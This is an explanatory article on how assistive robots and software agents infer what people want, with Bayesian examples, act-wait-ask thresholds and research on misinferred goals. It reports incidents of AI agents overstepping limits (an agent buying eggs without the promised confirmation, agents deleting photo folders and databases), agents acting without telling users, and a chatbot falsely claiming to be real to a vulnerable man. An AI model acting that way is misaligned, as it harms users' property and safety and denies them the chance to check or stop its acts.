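# Harms from helping robots that misread what people want

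## How helping robots work out what a person wants

A helping robot is a machine that physically assists a person, either on instruction or on its own initiative. Examples include vacuum cleaners that run on a timer, guide robots in public buildings, robot arms that help a disabled person reach for a cup, and humanoids that fold laundry on request. Researchers also build simulated helpers that do the same kind of work in a virtual home. All of these depend, to very different degrees, on goal inference, which means estimating what a person is trying to achieve from their actions, words and surroundings. When the estimate is wrong, the robot can successfully complete a task that nobody wanted.

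People learn to infer others' goals early in life. MIT CSAIL's *Building machines that better understand human goals* describes an experiment by Warneken and Tomasello in which an 18-month-old watches a man carry a stack of books to a closed cabinet. The man bangs the books against the door several times and makes a puzzled noise, and the toddler walks over and opens the doors without being asked. Taken literally, the man was only knocking books against a cabinet, but the child inferred his goal from the failed attempt. A robot that offers help has to make a similar inference.

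### The cycle, and two ways it goes wrong

A helping robot works in a cycle. It observes the person and the room, infers a goal, chooses whether and how to help, acts, and then observes again, because its action has changed the room and the person has been acting too. *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) presents this cycle as an algorithm for a simulated helper in a virtual apartment. At each time step, the program revises its estimate of the goal, plans some help, carries out only the first action of the plan, and checks what the person did in the meantime. It then plans again, so little of its work is wasted if the person changes their mind.

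In one run, a simulated person had the goal of laying the kitchen table for three. At step 2 the person walked towards the dishwasher, and the helper dropped its hypotheses about items that were not in it, such as apples and salmon. At step 8 the person took a fork. The helper now had high confidence that the task was to lay a table for at least one, and it made its first move, towards a plate. At step 10 the person headed for the kitchen table, which made the location clear. The number of places became clear later. The helper had stood idle for the first eight steps, which was the right choice given what it knew.

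This cycle can lead to two kinds of failure. In an execution error, the robot has the right goal but perceives, moves or grips wrongly, as when it squeezes a wine glass until it breaks while putting it away. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) has a headline about this worry, keeping home robots from crushing the glassware. In a goal error, the robot acts on a wrong belief about what the person wants, however well it carries out the action. For example, it might carry two plates safely to the dining table when the person meant to eat on the sofa. Better hands would have prevented the broken glass but not this mistake.

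A robot that misidentifies an object and a robot that misunderstands what a person wants can look alike from outside. If a robot puts a mug in the wrong cupboard, its cameras may have mistaken the mug for a bowl, or it may have had the wrong idea of where the household keeps its mugs. The two errors have different remedies, so it matters which one occurred.

### Goal inference as probability

The usual way to formalise goal inference is Bayes' rule, which combines what the robot expected beforehand with what it has just seen:

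P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The last term is the prior, the probability of the goal before the person did anything. The middle term, the likelihood, is the probability that someone with that goal would act as the person did. The robot multiplies the two for every goal on its list and scales the products so they add up to one. The resulting probabilities are the robot's belief.

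In a case adapted from an illustration by Puig and colleagues, a person takes two plates from a kitchen cupboard and sets them on the counter. The robot could carry them to the dining table or to the coffee table in front of the sofa. Suppose that four people live here and eat at the dining table on 80% of evenings. Those meals are mostly for all four, so someone takes out exactly two plates for only 30% of them. Meals on the sofa are more often for two, and someone takes out exactly two plates for 60% of them. These numbers are invented to illustrate a real method.

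| Goal | Prior | Probability of taking two plates | Product | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dining table | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Coffee table | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.33 |

The dining table is still the better guess, though the robot should be less sure of it than before the cupboard opened. If the robot's probabilities are accurate and it carries the plates there immediately, it will be wrong one time in three.

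An action changes the robot's belief only through the ratio of its likelihoods under the two goals. Opening the cupboard door is equally probable under both, so it carries no information about which table the person wants. But if a step towards the sofa is four times as probable for someone heading to the coffee table as for someone heading to the dining table, the odds go from two to one in favour of the dining table to two to one against it, and one more second of watching has reversed the robot's best guess.

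One common source of the likelihoods is inverse planning. For each candidate goal, the program works out what a sensible person would do to reach it, then compares that plan with what the person it is watching does. MIT CSAIL explains a version of the method, presented in 2020, with the example of watching a friend cook. You guess the next few steps your friend might take, keep the guesses that fit what happens, and plan a few steps ahead again. Once you see dough, you can rule out everything except baked goods. If you then see sliced apples or pecans, you can narrow the options to a particular pie and offer to help.

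Planning only a few steps ahead also helped because people plan that way too, and make mistakes as a result. A program that assumes perfect planning will treat a failed attempt as evidence that the person never wanted the thing, so it would misread the man with the books. The 2020 method, which allowed for such mistakes, inferred the right goal 75% of the time and ran 20 to 150 times faster than an older technique. Its tests covered fairly small problems with a fixed list of goals. The fixed list limits the robot, because if the two plates are for a neighbour at the door, it will still divide all of its belief between the two tables.

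Puig and colleagues gave their helper household tasks that came in 661 variants. Laying a table accounted for only 12 of these (one to three places, water glasses or wine glasses, kitchen table or coffee table), while loading a dishwasher accounted for 315. Planning for every variant at every step would take too long, so a neural network first proposes 20 candidate goals. A planner predicts the person's next 15 steps under each one, and the program discards a candidate as soon as the person does something that isn't in the plan for that goal. The program then uses the share of remaining candidates that include, say, a plate on the coffee table as the probability that the person needs a plate there. This is a rough form of Bayesian updating, because it only keeps or discards candidates, but it is fast enough to run while the person works.

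The robot must still decide how to act on its belief about what the person wants. Puig and colleagues score each possible piece of help by multiplying the probability that the person needs it by the number of steps it would save, then subtracting the robot's own effort and any extra disturbance to the room. If carrying the plates to the dining table would save 12 steps when the guess is right, and the guess has a two-thirds chance of being right, the average saving is 8 steps. Fetching two forks and handing them to the person might save only 9 steps, but it would save them at either table, so it is the better choice if the effort and disturbance are the same. Similarly, in the original illustration, the person has picked up two forks but the table is unclear, so the helper hands over two plates without choosing a table.

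In the tests, a helper that considered several possible goals saved more time than one that acted only on the most probable goal. The ranking was the same when ten human participants controlled the simulated person in the virtual apartment, although that is a small sample.

### Three levels of initiative

The scoring rule doesn't count the effort a person spends correcting a wrong guess. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, include that effort by comparing each day with the same day without the robot. They define the robot's worth as ΔV − ΔC, where ΔV is the change in the value of what gets done and ΔC is the change in the total effort that the person and the robot spend. A robot that never leaves its charging dock scores zero, and one that saves a walk by taking the plates to the right table scores above zero. A robot can easily score below zero, and so be worse than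 no robot, for example if it takes the plates to the wrong table and adds a walk.

Patel and Chernova, two roboticists at the Georgia Institute of Technology, then sort helping robots by whether they know the person's goal and the "human policy" in advance. Patel and Chernova use "human policy" to mean which action the person will take in each situation to reach the goal. This gives three levels, shown here with the plates.

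| Level | What the robot knows | What it still has to work out | With the plates |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, reactive | Goal and human policy | Nothing about the person | The person has asked for two plates on the coffee table and left the room |
| L1, collaborative | Goal only | The person's next steps and preferred order | The robot knows that the meal is for two at the coffee table, but not whether the person will fetch plates or glasses first |
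| L2, unprompted | Neither | The goal, the method and the right moment | The robot sees two plates come out of the cupboard |

At L0 the robot puts all its belief on one goal, so an error about the goal can come only from the instruction. At L1 the robot may still misjudge the next step, such as by reaching for the plates just as the person does. This is a nuisance, but the plates were meant for that table anyway. At L2 the robot spreads its belief over every goal on the list. If it acts on the most likely one, its chance of being wrong is the combined probability of the other goals. In the plates example, that chance is one third with only two candidate goals, and a real kitchen has many more.

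L2 also allows the robot to prepare for things the person has not started. The robot has no actions from which to infer the goal, so it has to rely on the person's habits and the state of the room. It also can't observe much of what determines the goal, such as whether the person is hungry or tired, or whether a friend has just phoned. In Patel and Chernova's simulated households, 62% of their robot's moves towards a current goal were right, compared with 53% of its moves towards a predicted goal.

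Waiting for more evidence would reduce these errors, but Patel and Chernova point out that a robot may have no time left to help if it waits until its belief settles on one goal. A robot that has learned the household's routine can start the eight o'clock coffee before anyone reaches for a cup, but if it only copies habitual actions, it has no information about their purpose.

Patel and Chernova argue that telling a robot everything you want is itself work, and they cite user studies in which people preferred a robot that learns their habits to one that needs constant direction. They also think that exact knowledge of the goal is realistic only in settings such as factory assembly. This seems right for most household requests. "Tidy the living room", for example, doesn't specify where each thing belongs or which of the papers on the floor are rubbish, so even a robot that acts only on command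 has to infer some of what the person wants.

### Helping robots in use in late 2026

The robots that people own in large numbers do little to work out what their owners want. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, counted almost 34.2 million consumer robots sold in 2025, according to its release published by LiveNews.co.nz, *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Most have been domestic machines for the mass market. A robot vacuum cleaner follows a schedule or a button press, and its owner's goal is rarely in doubt.

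In public places, the IFR's category of hospitality robots consists mainly of machines that guide visitors, give information or provide telepresence, in which a distant person appears and moves about through the robot. IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) reports sales of nearly 16,700 medical robots in 2024. Surgical robots, which a surgeon controls, contributed most to growth in that market the following year. The federation draws its figures from a changing sample of suppliers and warns against comparing reports from different years, so the figures give only a rough sense of scale.

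Goal inference would matter most in general-purpose humanoids, which are still rare. About 7,000 full-size humanoids were sold worldwide for commercial and professional use in 2025. The IFR adds that most current applications are specialised and often need a human to operate the robot remotely.

The best-known home model is 1X's NEO. Merritt (2026) reported in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* that it still needs help with chores. According to the company's launch statement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), NEO works from a list of chores, a button or a spoken command, and the owner can book a "1X Expert" to guide it through a chore it does not know. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* explains that these experts wear virtual-reality headsets and steer the robot during hours the owner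 has scheduled. During these sessions, the human expert does much of the work of inferring what the owner wants, though from camera images of a stranger's home.

NEO's maker, 1X, does advertise some inference by the robot. NEO can recognise the ingredients on a kitchen counter and suggest a dish, but the owner can ignore the suggestion. In January, 1X (2026) announced a new AI model that it said would let NEO turn "any request" into an action. This would widen the range of instructions NEO can follow, but the robot would still start from an instruction.

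Outside observers have been more doubtful about how much NEO can do alone. In *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X’s NEO humanoid*, Crowe (2025) saw a major gap between its abilities and the autonomous robot that 1X had promised for 2026, and in July 2026 Vargas still thought it needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores. Production capacity is less of an obstacle. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* (2026) put the new plant's first-year capacity at 10,000 robots. Even so, in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, Koetsier (2026) still called NEO "upcoming" on 3 November, and the chief executive's promise of home deliveries within the year had not yet been met.

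Household robots that infer a person's goal and act on it without being asked are still mostly confined to research. Puig and colleagues tested theirs in virtual apartments, as did Patel and Chernova, who note that studying such help with real people is costly and risky, especially over the long periods it requires.

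## Why a wrong guess costs more when the assistant acts physically

A chatbot can misjudge what someone wants as easily as a robot can, but its mistake is easier to undo. Suppose a person standing at the counter with two plates asks a chatbot for help with dinner and gets tips for laying the dining table, when they meant to eat on the sofa. They can ignore the reply or type a correction. A robot that made the same mistake would already have carried the plates to the dining table, and somebody would have to fetch them back.

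### What changes when the assistant can move things

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) calls chat failures visible and recoverable because the user can notice the error and discard the text before anything outside the conversation changes. The paper is about software agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. An agent that makes the same mistake may delete a record or send a payment. It also tends to act silently, without logging what information it lacked or giving anyone a chance to object. A robot that simply sets off with the plates gives just as little warning.

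Readers sometimes miss an AI system's mistakes. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 publicly reported failures of AI systems, from simple chatbots to agents that work alone. In one, Deloitte gave an Australian government department a A$440,000 report containing fabricated academic references, which an academic outside the firm spotted only after publication. Readers can still catch some mistakes before anyone acts on them, but a robot's mistaken movement goes unchecked unless someone is watching and speaks up in time.

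Undoing a physical act is also harder. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for restoring things exactly after a software agent's mistake. There must be a full record of the earlier state, whoever is undoing the act must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen the change or acted on it. A private document with a version history can meet all three, and so can a mug in the wrong cupboard if the robot remembers the right one. A broken mug fails the second condition, because nobody can restore it even with a perfect record of how it looked. The owner can buy another, which Waghmare and Sufi would class as compensation, and how well that works depends on whether the owner minds the difference.

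Even when an undo works, it can destroy later work. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a file to its state before the agent's edit, they also erased whatever a colleague had written since. Similarly, if a robot wrongly tidies a desk at nine and puts everything back at noon, it will undo the sorting its owner did at eleven.

A robot also takes up room. On its way to the wrong table, it may block the gap between the counter and the stove just when the person needs to get through with a hot pan. With an unwanted chat reply, the reader can scroll past it.

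Household supplies are limited, too. A chatbot can draft a letter five times without using anything up, but a robot that uses the last two eggs for an omelette leaves none for the cake someone planned to bake. The robot also can't do other tasks while it makes the omelette.

Wrong help can also use up much of a person's limited time. In their simulated households, Patel and Chernova counted an extra action each time the person had to put back something the robot had moved. They noted that a displaced object can cause more trouble than the extra walk, since someone may have to search for a cereal bowl that the robot shelved in the wrong place. With a language model playing the person, two of the methods they tested created far more work than they saved. A household that would have needed 100 actions without a robot needed about 260 with one method and 275 with the other. Patel and Chernova's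 own method cut the number to about 82. The two highest figures show how quickly small corrections add up, although they come from a simulated person who kept correcting the robot indefinitely, where a real one would have switched it off.

Robots can also hurt people directly. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embodied AI* that a purely virtual system can cause harm by misinterpreting a goal, but it can't directly hit, cut or bump someone as a robot can. If a care robot wrongly believes that a man wants to stand up, even a smooth and well-aimed pull on his arm may hurt him. Perlo and colleagues list misspecified goals as one of several causes of accidental harm, along with hardware faults and a poor grasp of how objects behave, but they don't estimate how much each contributes.

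Finally, a physical act affects whoever is nearby. The plates may belong to a flatmate, or a toddler may be sitting in the robot's path. These bystanders gave no instruction, and a robot that infers its user's goal may not infer theirs. Wang and colleagues include a case involving only a smart speaker. A German man's Alexa began playing music at full volume at two in the morning while he was out, and he couldn't stop it from his phone. His neighbours, who couldn't control it either, called the police, who entered the flat and unplugged it.

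### When to act, wait or ask

Each of these differences raises the loss from a wrong guess, and the larger that loss, the surer an assistant should be before it acts. The standard way to work out how sure it should be comes from office software. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's email program that estimated from the text of a message how likely the user was to want to schedule a meeting. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

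Let p be the probability that the guess is right. Let B be the benefit of acting on a right guess and L the loss from acting on a wrong one, both measured against doing nothing. On average, acting is worth pB − (1 − p)L and waiting is worth zero, so acting beats waiting when

p > L / (B + L)

Equivalently, the odds that the guess is right must be higher than L divided by B. If a wrong act does twice as much harm as a right one does good, the robot needs odds of better than two to one.

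The robot may also be able to ask, at a cost q for the interruption. If the answer settles the matter, the robot goes on to do the right thing, and the outcome is worth B − q whatever the robot believed beforehand. Acting without asking is better only when pB − (1 − p)L is greater than B − q, which rearranges to

p > 1 − q / (B + L)

B appears next to L because a wrong act does damage and also misses the benefit that a question would have secured.

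The table applies both formulas to three wrong guesses, with B = 30 and q = 3. The units are roughly seconds of someone's effort, and the numbers are invented. The 3,000 stands in for something that no amount of effort would replace.

| Wrong guess | L | Act rather than wait if p is above | Act rather than ask if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chat suggestion that the person discards | 5 | 14% | 91% |
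| An object put in the wrong room | 60 | 67% | 97% |
| An irreplaceable object thrown away | 3,000 | 99% | 99.9% |

The robot with the two plates was two-thirds sure of the dining table. Suppose it is equally sure in three other cases. Making a chat suggestion is then worth about 18 on average. Moving an object that might end up in the wrong room exactly breaks even, so the robot might as well stay where it is. Throwing away something irreplaceable loses 980 on average.

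The 91% threshold for answering without asking first is too high for most chats, because the formula assumes that a wrong act uses up the chance to help. After a wrong reply, the person can usually type what they meant and still get the benefit, so the only loss is the 5 for the useless reply. The threshold then becomes 1 − q/L, which is 40%, so a chatbot can often answer first and let the user correct it. A robot gains little from acting first in this way. With the same allowance for a second chance, the threshold for the wrong room drops only from 97% to 95%, and there is no second chance once an object has gone to the incinerator.

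With these numbers a question is worth 27, so asking always beats waiting if somebody is there to answer. That changes if the person may not want help at all, as with LookOut. A question then helps only if the answer is yes, so the robot should ask only when p is above q/B, which is 10% here. A question is also much more disruptive when the person is asleep or on the phone, which raises q. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a robot that asks only when its uncertainty about the goal outweighs the disruption of asking.

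All of this depends on p being accurate, and the higher the threshold, the less room there is for error. Suppose a robot reports 99.9% confidence that certain objects are rubbish but is right only 99% of the time. It passes the strictest test in the table, yet throwing the objects away leaves its owner slightly worse off, on average, than having no help (0.99 × 30 − 0.01 × 3,000 = −0.3). Telling 99.9% accuracy from 99% would take hundreds of observed decisions, and few households give a robot that many decisions in which something precious could be thrown out.

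### When waiting is the expensive choice

Acting can be the right choice even when L is high, because B can be high as well. Suppose a care robot sees a woman sway beside her bed. If she is falling, steadying her could save her from a broken hip, so let B be 3,000. If she was only reaching for her slippers, she gets a fright and an awkward grip on the arm, so let L be 60. The threshold for acting is 60/3,060, or about 2%, so the robot should steady her even though she is probably fine. Asking first would not help, because if she is falling, she would hit the floor before she could answer.

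The result depends on how gently the robot can do it. If its grip might break a frail wrist or pull her over, L could also be 3,000, and the threshold rises to 50%. Better hands can make a wrong guess less harmful and so allow the robot to help earlier.

Horvitz noted milder versions of the same effect on a desktop computer. Failing to help users does more harm when they are in a hurry, so the program should then act on weaker evidence. It should wait for stronger evidence when they are deep in another task, because an unwanted calendar window is more disruptive then. Screen size also mattered, because a needless window is less of a nuisance on a larger screen. The right confidence level for acting therefore varies across a household, and even over the day for a single task.

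### Keeping options open

A robot can often choose an action that does less harm if its guess is wrong. Suppose it is 95% sure that a box of old papers is rubbish. With B = 30 and L = 3,000, throwing the box away has an average value of about −120. If the robot instead leaves the box by the front door for the owner to check, it saves the owner less work, say 20, but the loss is only about 5 if the papers matter, so the average value is about +19. Horvitz's design principles include the same idea, that an uncertain program should do less but do it correctly. When LookOut couldn't tell which day an email meant, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user.

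The average understates the case for the front door because it ignores that the robot's belief may change. By evening, the owner may have walked past and taken out a birth certificate. A single step towards the sofa reversed the robot's best guess about the two plates, and a robot that has carried plates to the wrong table can carry them back. But once it has sent the papers to the incinerator, new evidence can't help it recover them. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian make a similar point about tasks with many steps, where an early act that nobody can reverse limits every later correction, so its full harm includes everything that follows from it. Some researchers account for this in the program itself by penalizing actions that leave it unable to reach situations it otherwise could have.

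Reversible mistakes still do harm if nobody hears about them. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested software agents on requests that could fit more than one item. In one set-up, four of the 13 agents tested acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often when the act was reversible, as the rule recommends. But of the 12 agents that went ahead in another set-up, 11 told the user about it in at most half of those runs. When the act was an irreversible cancellation, one model mentioned the other possible match in 63% of the runs in which it acted, but only after the cancellation had gone through. A box by the front door is hard to overlook, but a letter that the robot has filed in the wrong drawer may stay there for years, even though moving it back would take a few seconds.

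### Software agents and advice that people follow

The formulas apply to software as well as robots, because L is high whenever an act does lasting damage before anyone has checked it. In February 2025, Washington Post technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. In his column, reprinted by the NZ Herald, he recalls giving Operator his logins for grocery services without thinking about the credit cards saved there. Operator found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order, then switched to Instacart and bought a dozen. The AI Incident Database's *Instacart* page lists the bill as $31.43. OpenAI had said that Operator would ask for confirmation before a purchase, but it reportedly didn't.

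This was a goal error without a robot. Fowler wanted a price comparison, and the agent competently made a purchase. The wider record also suggests that the important factor is whether anyone checks an act before it takes effect. Wang and colleagues found 60 incidents in which people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it. In 54 of them the system was working largely on its own, although such systems were involved in only about a third of all the incidents they studied. They warn that their counts reflect what reached the public rather than how often things go wrong. Still, the pattern makes sense, and it means that a chatbot with a credit card is more like a household robot than like a chatbot that only writes.

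Chat advice can also lead to physical harm. One chatbot, playing a character, told a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment that it was real and gave him an address where they could meet. He died while trying to travel there. Every chat reply has a reader, but this man was in no position to judge what he read.

The 14% threshold therefore applies only to suggestions that people discard when they are wrong. Suppose one reader in a hundred follows a bad suggestion and loses 3,000, while the other 99 lose 5 each. The average loss is about 35, which raises the threshold for offering the suggestion to 54%. A review step reduces the expected loss only to the extent that it catches errors, and a frightened person reading medical advice at night may not catch many.

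### What remains special about bodies and rooms

Both objections are right, so the main distinction is whether anyone effectively checks the act. Physical acts still differ from most unchecked software acts, above all in what happens after a mistake.

In February 2026 the investor Nick Davidov asked Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop. The agent asked permission to delete some temporary Office files, and he agreed, according to dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files*. It then deleted a folder with 15 years of family photographs. This was closer to an execution error than a goal error, since the agent explained afterwards that it had mistaken the folder for a different, empty one. Landymore, in *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*, reports that the photographs were not in the computer's trash. Davidov recovered them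 after Apple's support staff pointed him to a feature that restores files from an earlier backup.

By the numbers in the table, this was the 3,000 case, and a phone call largely reversed it. Other digital losses have also been reversed. Tom's Hardware describes an agent that wiped a website's database, which held two and a half years of records, along with the snapshots its owner had relied on as backups. Amazon's support team helped restore the data within about a day. Recovery isn't guaranteed. Wang and colleagues describe a Google agent that erased a drive partition, most of which its owner never got back. But permanent data loss usually happens because nobody made a copy in time, whereas a hip, a cooked meal or the only print of a photograph can't be backed up.

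Developers can also test a software agent's plan on a copy of the files, or have the agent preview its changes before making them. A robot can rehearse in a simulated kitchen, but it has to act in the real one, which may contain something the simulation left out, such as a toddler.

A robot's access is also harder to limit. Davidov afterwards advised keeping such agents away from anything hard to repair, and a computer user can do that by giving the agent access to a single folder. A robot that is useful in a kitchen can reach most of what is in it, including the knives. Digital transactions also leave records. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a payment system whose records can show what information each party received, which helps in a dispute but doesn't prevent an unapproved purchase. A robot may move someone's keys without leaving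 any record of it.

Stopping is also harder. A user can generally shut down a program without making things worse, though that doesn't undo what the program has already done. A robot halfway through lifting someone out of bed has to finish the movement or lower the person safely, even if it has just learned that they wanted to stay in bed.

Physical action does have one advantage in that it tends to be slow and easy to see. A coding agent described by Wang and colleagues deleted a company's database and all its backups in about nine seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene. A robot crossing a living room with two plates might take just as long, but a person on the sofa can see where it is heading and call out. That only works if someone is watching, and Patel and Chernova expect home robots to do much of their work while people are out or busy.

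## How robots come to infer the wrong goal

The rules for acting, waiting and asking all depend on the robot's belief about what the person wants. If that belief is wrong, a robot can follow the rules exactly and still lay the table in a way the person didn't want, even when its cameras have recorded every movement correctly.

### Early actions fit several goals

Most tasks begin with steps they share with other tasks. Someone fetching berries could be making a smoothie, a parfait or a bowl of oatmeal. While the person's actions fit every goal the robot is considering equally well, the robot's belief stays at its prior, which in the plates example favoured the dining table by 80% to 20%. A robot that acts at that point will assume the usual goal, which works on the household's usual evenings but leads to mistakes when people want something else.

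This ambiguity can last through most of a task. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, a simulated cook and a simulated robot took turns preparing one of 30 recipes, averaging about 23 steps. On average over 967 trials, a robot that only watched the cook's actions first guessed the right recipe 23% of the way through the meal's preparation, but made its last wrong guess 77% of the way through.

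BALI, the method the researchers were testing, also uses what the cook says about the meal, such as "sweet" or "breakfast". In one version of the test, they gave it all 30 recipes and many ways of making each, and its last wrong guess still came 58% of the way through. BALI caused only 0.12 extra steps per meal, though, because it favours actions that suit several of the remaining recipes. When the robot could also ask questions, its last wrong guess came 9% of the way through. It asked about 1.2 questions per meal, so one answer from the cook usually gave it the information it had lacked.

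### The true goal is not on the list

A robot that uses Bayes' rule to infer a person's goal compares the goals on its list only with one another. Their probabilities must sum to one, so evidence against all of the goals can't lower every probability.

Suppose, as before, that the two plates are for a neighbour at the front door and the robot's list contains only the two tables. The sofa is on the way to the door. Once the person has taken out the plates, the robot gives the coffee table a probability of 33%. Each step towards the sofa again multiplies the coffee table's odds by four, so three steps raise it to 97%.

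The person then walks past the sofa and, still holding the plates, reaches for the door handle. Someone about to eat at either table would do this with a probability of perhaps one in a thousand. Because that probability is the same for both tables, their relative odds don't change, and the robot still assigns a 97% probability to the coffee table. Given the penalty used earlier for putting an object in the wrong room, that is just high enough for the robot to start carrying forks to the coffee table without asking.

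A robot that had listed visiting the neighbour as a possible goal, even at 2%, would have corrected its mistake. The table assumes that someone visiting the neighbour is as likely to walk towards the sofa as someone heading for the coffee table, and then has a 50% chance of reaching for the handle.

| What the person has done | Coffee table, if the robot lists two goals | Coffee table, if it lists three | Neighbour, if it lists three |
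|---|---|---|---|
| Taken two plates | 33% | 33% | 2% |
| Walked three steps towards the sofa | 97% | 92% | 6% |
| Reached for the door handle | 97% | 3% | 97% |

Both robots saw the same behaviour from the person. The most important evidence was that neither table explained this behaviour, but the robot with two goals lost that information when it scaled its probabilities to sum to one.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, proposed a way to keep that information. Their robot assumes that

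P(action | goal, β) ∝ e^(−β × cost of the action under that goal)

where β measures how closely the person's actions fit the goal. At β = 0 the person might as well be acting at random, and at a high β they act almost perfectly. Most earlier methods fixed β in advance. Bobu and colleagues had the robot estimate it along with the goal, so that a low β for every goal warns that the right one may be missing.

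They tested this with a robot arm that carried a cup while people pushed it to correct its path. In one example, a person pushed to keep the cup upright, but the robot's model of what people might want covered only the cup's distance from the table. With a fixed β, the robot took the pushes as evidence about that distance and began to swing up and down. In a study with 12 participants, estimating β brought the robot's behaviour significantly closer to what people wanted when its model left out their concern, and did no measurable harm when the model included it.

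The warning fails when a goal on the robot's list happens to fit the person's guidance. Bobu and colleagues asked people to guide the robot's arm so that coffee would not spill on their clothes, a goal the robot's model did not include. Some of the paths also stayed clear of a laptop, and the robot concluded with high confidence that people wanted it to avoid the laptop. Paths that crossed the laptop lowered its confidence, so more varied examples help. A longer list of goals makes the problem harder to detect, because one of them is more likely to fit by accident.

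Newer systems try to avoid a fixed list of goals. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) notes that earlier shared-control robots often recognised only fixed locations or behaviours they had already seen. Its system instead uses large pretrained models to infer goals such as "open the oven". BALI has a language model propose goals and revise them as the meal proceeds. Without a recipe list or questions, it caused 4.9 extra steps per meal, against 11 to 13 for the alternatives. With the list it caused 1.9, so not knowing the possible goals added about three steps. When the robot could ask questions, a larger language model cut the extra steps from 4.1 to 3.1.

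An open list of possible goals can also make the robot's behaviour less steady. *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) reports that when vision-language models, which take both images and text, rank a person's possible goals, the top-ranked goal often switches back and forth. A robot that acts on each switch might set off for one table, then turn round and head for another.

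### People change their minds

The simplest form of Bayesian updating assumes the goal never changes, so old evidence keeps its weight after it stops being relevant. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that the goal is the dining table when a film comes on and the person decides to eat on the sofa. Each step towards the sofa still shifts the odds by a factor of four, but the odds now start at 99 to one against the sofa, so it takes four steps to reverse the robot's best guess, where one was enough before.

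A robot can limit this inertia by allowing for a small chance, at every step, that the goal has changed. But if it then gives too little weight to earlier actions, it loses evidence that still applies. For example, someone who switches from a salad to a stew still needs the vegetables they have chopped.

*I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that tries to work out which of a person's past actions still matter. It tracks several subsets of those actions and checks each against known ways of making the recipes. If none fits, the robot infers that the person has switched recipes, and looks for a set of earlier actions that, together with the latest action, could belong to the new one. In tests on all 870 ordered pairs of 30 recipes, a simulated cook abandoned the first recipe for the second at a random point. The robot settled on the new recipe sooner,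 and caused fewer extra steps, than a 2018 method that allows for changes but relies on a short history.

In a demonstration with a real robot, one of the researchers began a berry smoothie and then decided to make a fruit parfait. The robot had already fetched yogurt for the smoothie, and it had no sign of the change until the researcher put the yogurt in a glass instead of the blender. With the new method, the robot soon recognised the switch and fetched oatmeal. With the older method, it didn't recognise the switch until the last step. The new method still needs a complete list of recipes, so a switch to an unlisted dish would bring back the problem of the neighbour at the door.

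### People make mistakes and hold false beliefs

Someone who wants two plates might open the dishwasher, unaware that a flatmate has already put the clean dishes away. A robot that knows the plates are in the cupboard will treat this as evidence that the person doesn't want plates, and may decide that they want to load dirty cups. To avoid the error, it would have to estimate what the person believes about the kitchen as well as what they want.

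Researchers have tested this less than the other causes. BALI's simulated cooks never make mistakes. Ghose and colleagues included a cook who had a 10% chance of making a mistake at each step, and their robot still outperformed the 2018 method. But those were random mistakes, which later actions tend to contradict. Someone with a false belief can make several wrong moves in a row that all look purposeful, like opening the dishwasher, pulling out the lower rack and then checking the upper one.

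Estimating β helps only partly. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their robot can't tell whether a poor fit means the goal is missing or the person doesn't behave as its model predicts. If the robot then gives less weight to the person's actions, it will also learn more slowly from the correct ones.

### Speech is vague, misheard or ignored

Instructions can clarify a goal that a person's actions leave ambiguous, but people rarely say everything they mean. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) developed CLIPS, a program that assumes the person has a plan for both themselves and the robot and is mentioning only part of it. They tested it on puzzles in which a person wants one of four gems, often behind locked doors, and asks a robot for help. The person might ask for "the red key" when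 there are three red keys. For each gem, CLIPS multiplies the probability of the person's moves by the probability of their words, using a language model to estimate the probability of the words.

Across 30 puzzles, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74. It averaged 0.55 when given only the words and 0.31 when given only the moves, barely better than the 0.25 from treating all four gems as equally likely. Human participants averaged 0.67, and GPT-4V, a general-purpose model of the time, averaged only 0.29. CLIPS couldn't have reached 1, because some of the puzzles don't contain enough information to identify the goal. In one, the person asks for a yellow key while going to pick up a red one, which fits three of the four gems.

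The method also filled gaps in household requests. In one scene, the person puts three plates on the table and asks for "the forks and knives" without saying how many, and the plates suggest three of each. A robot that took such requests literally needed plans 48% longer on average. But CLIPS has to consider every goal on its list, which becomes impractical as the list grows.

A robot may mishear spoken instructions. In *SIFToM*, Ying, Liu and colleagues (2024) collected 280 spoken requests for household help and made versions with background noise, foreign accents and mispronounced words, for 3,080 recordings in total. Their program, SIFToM, first transcribes the request. If the transcript doesn't clearly indicate a valid task, the program considers what the person has been doing and which tasks would help with that.

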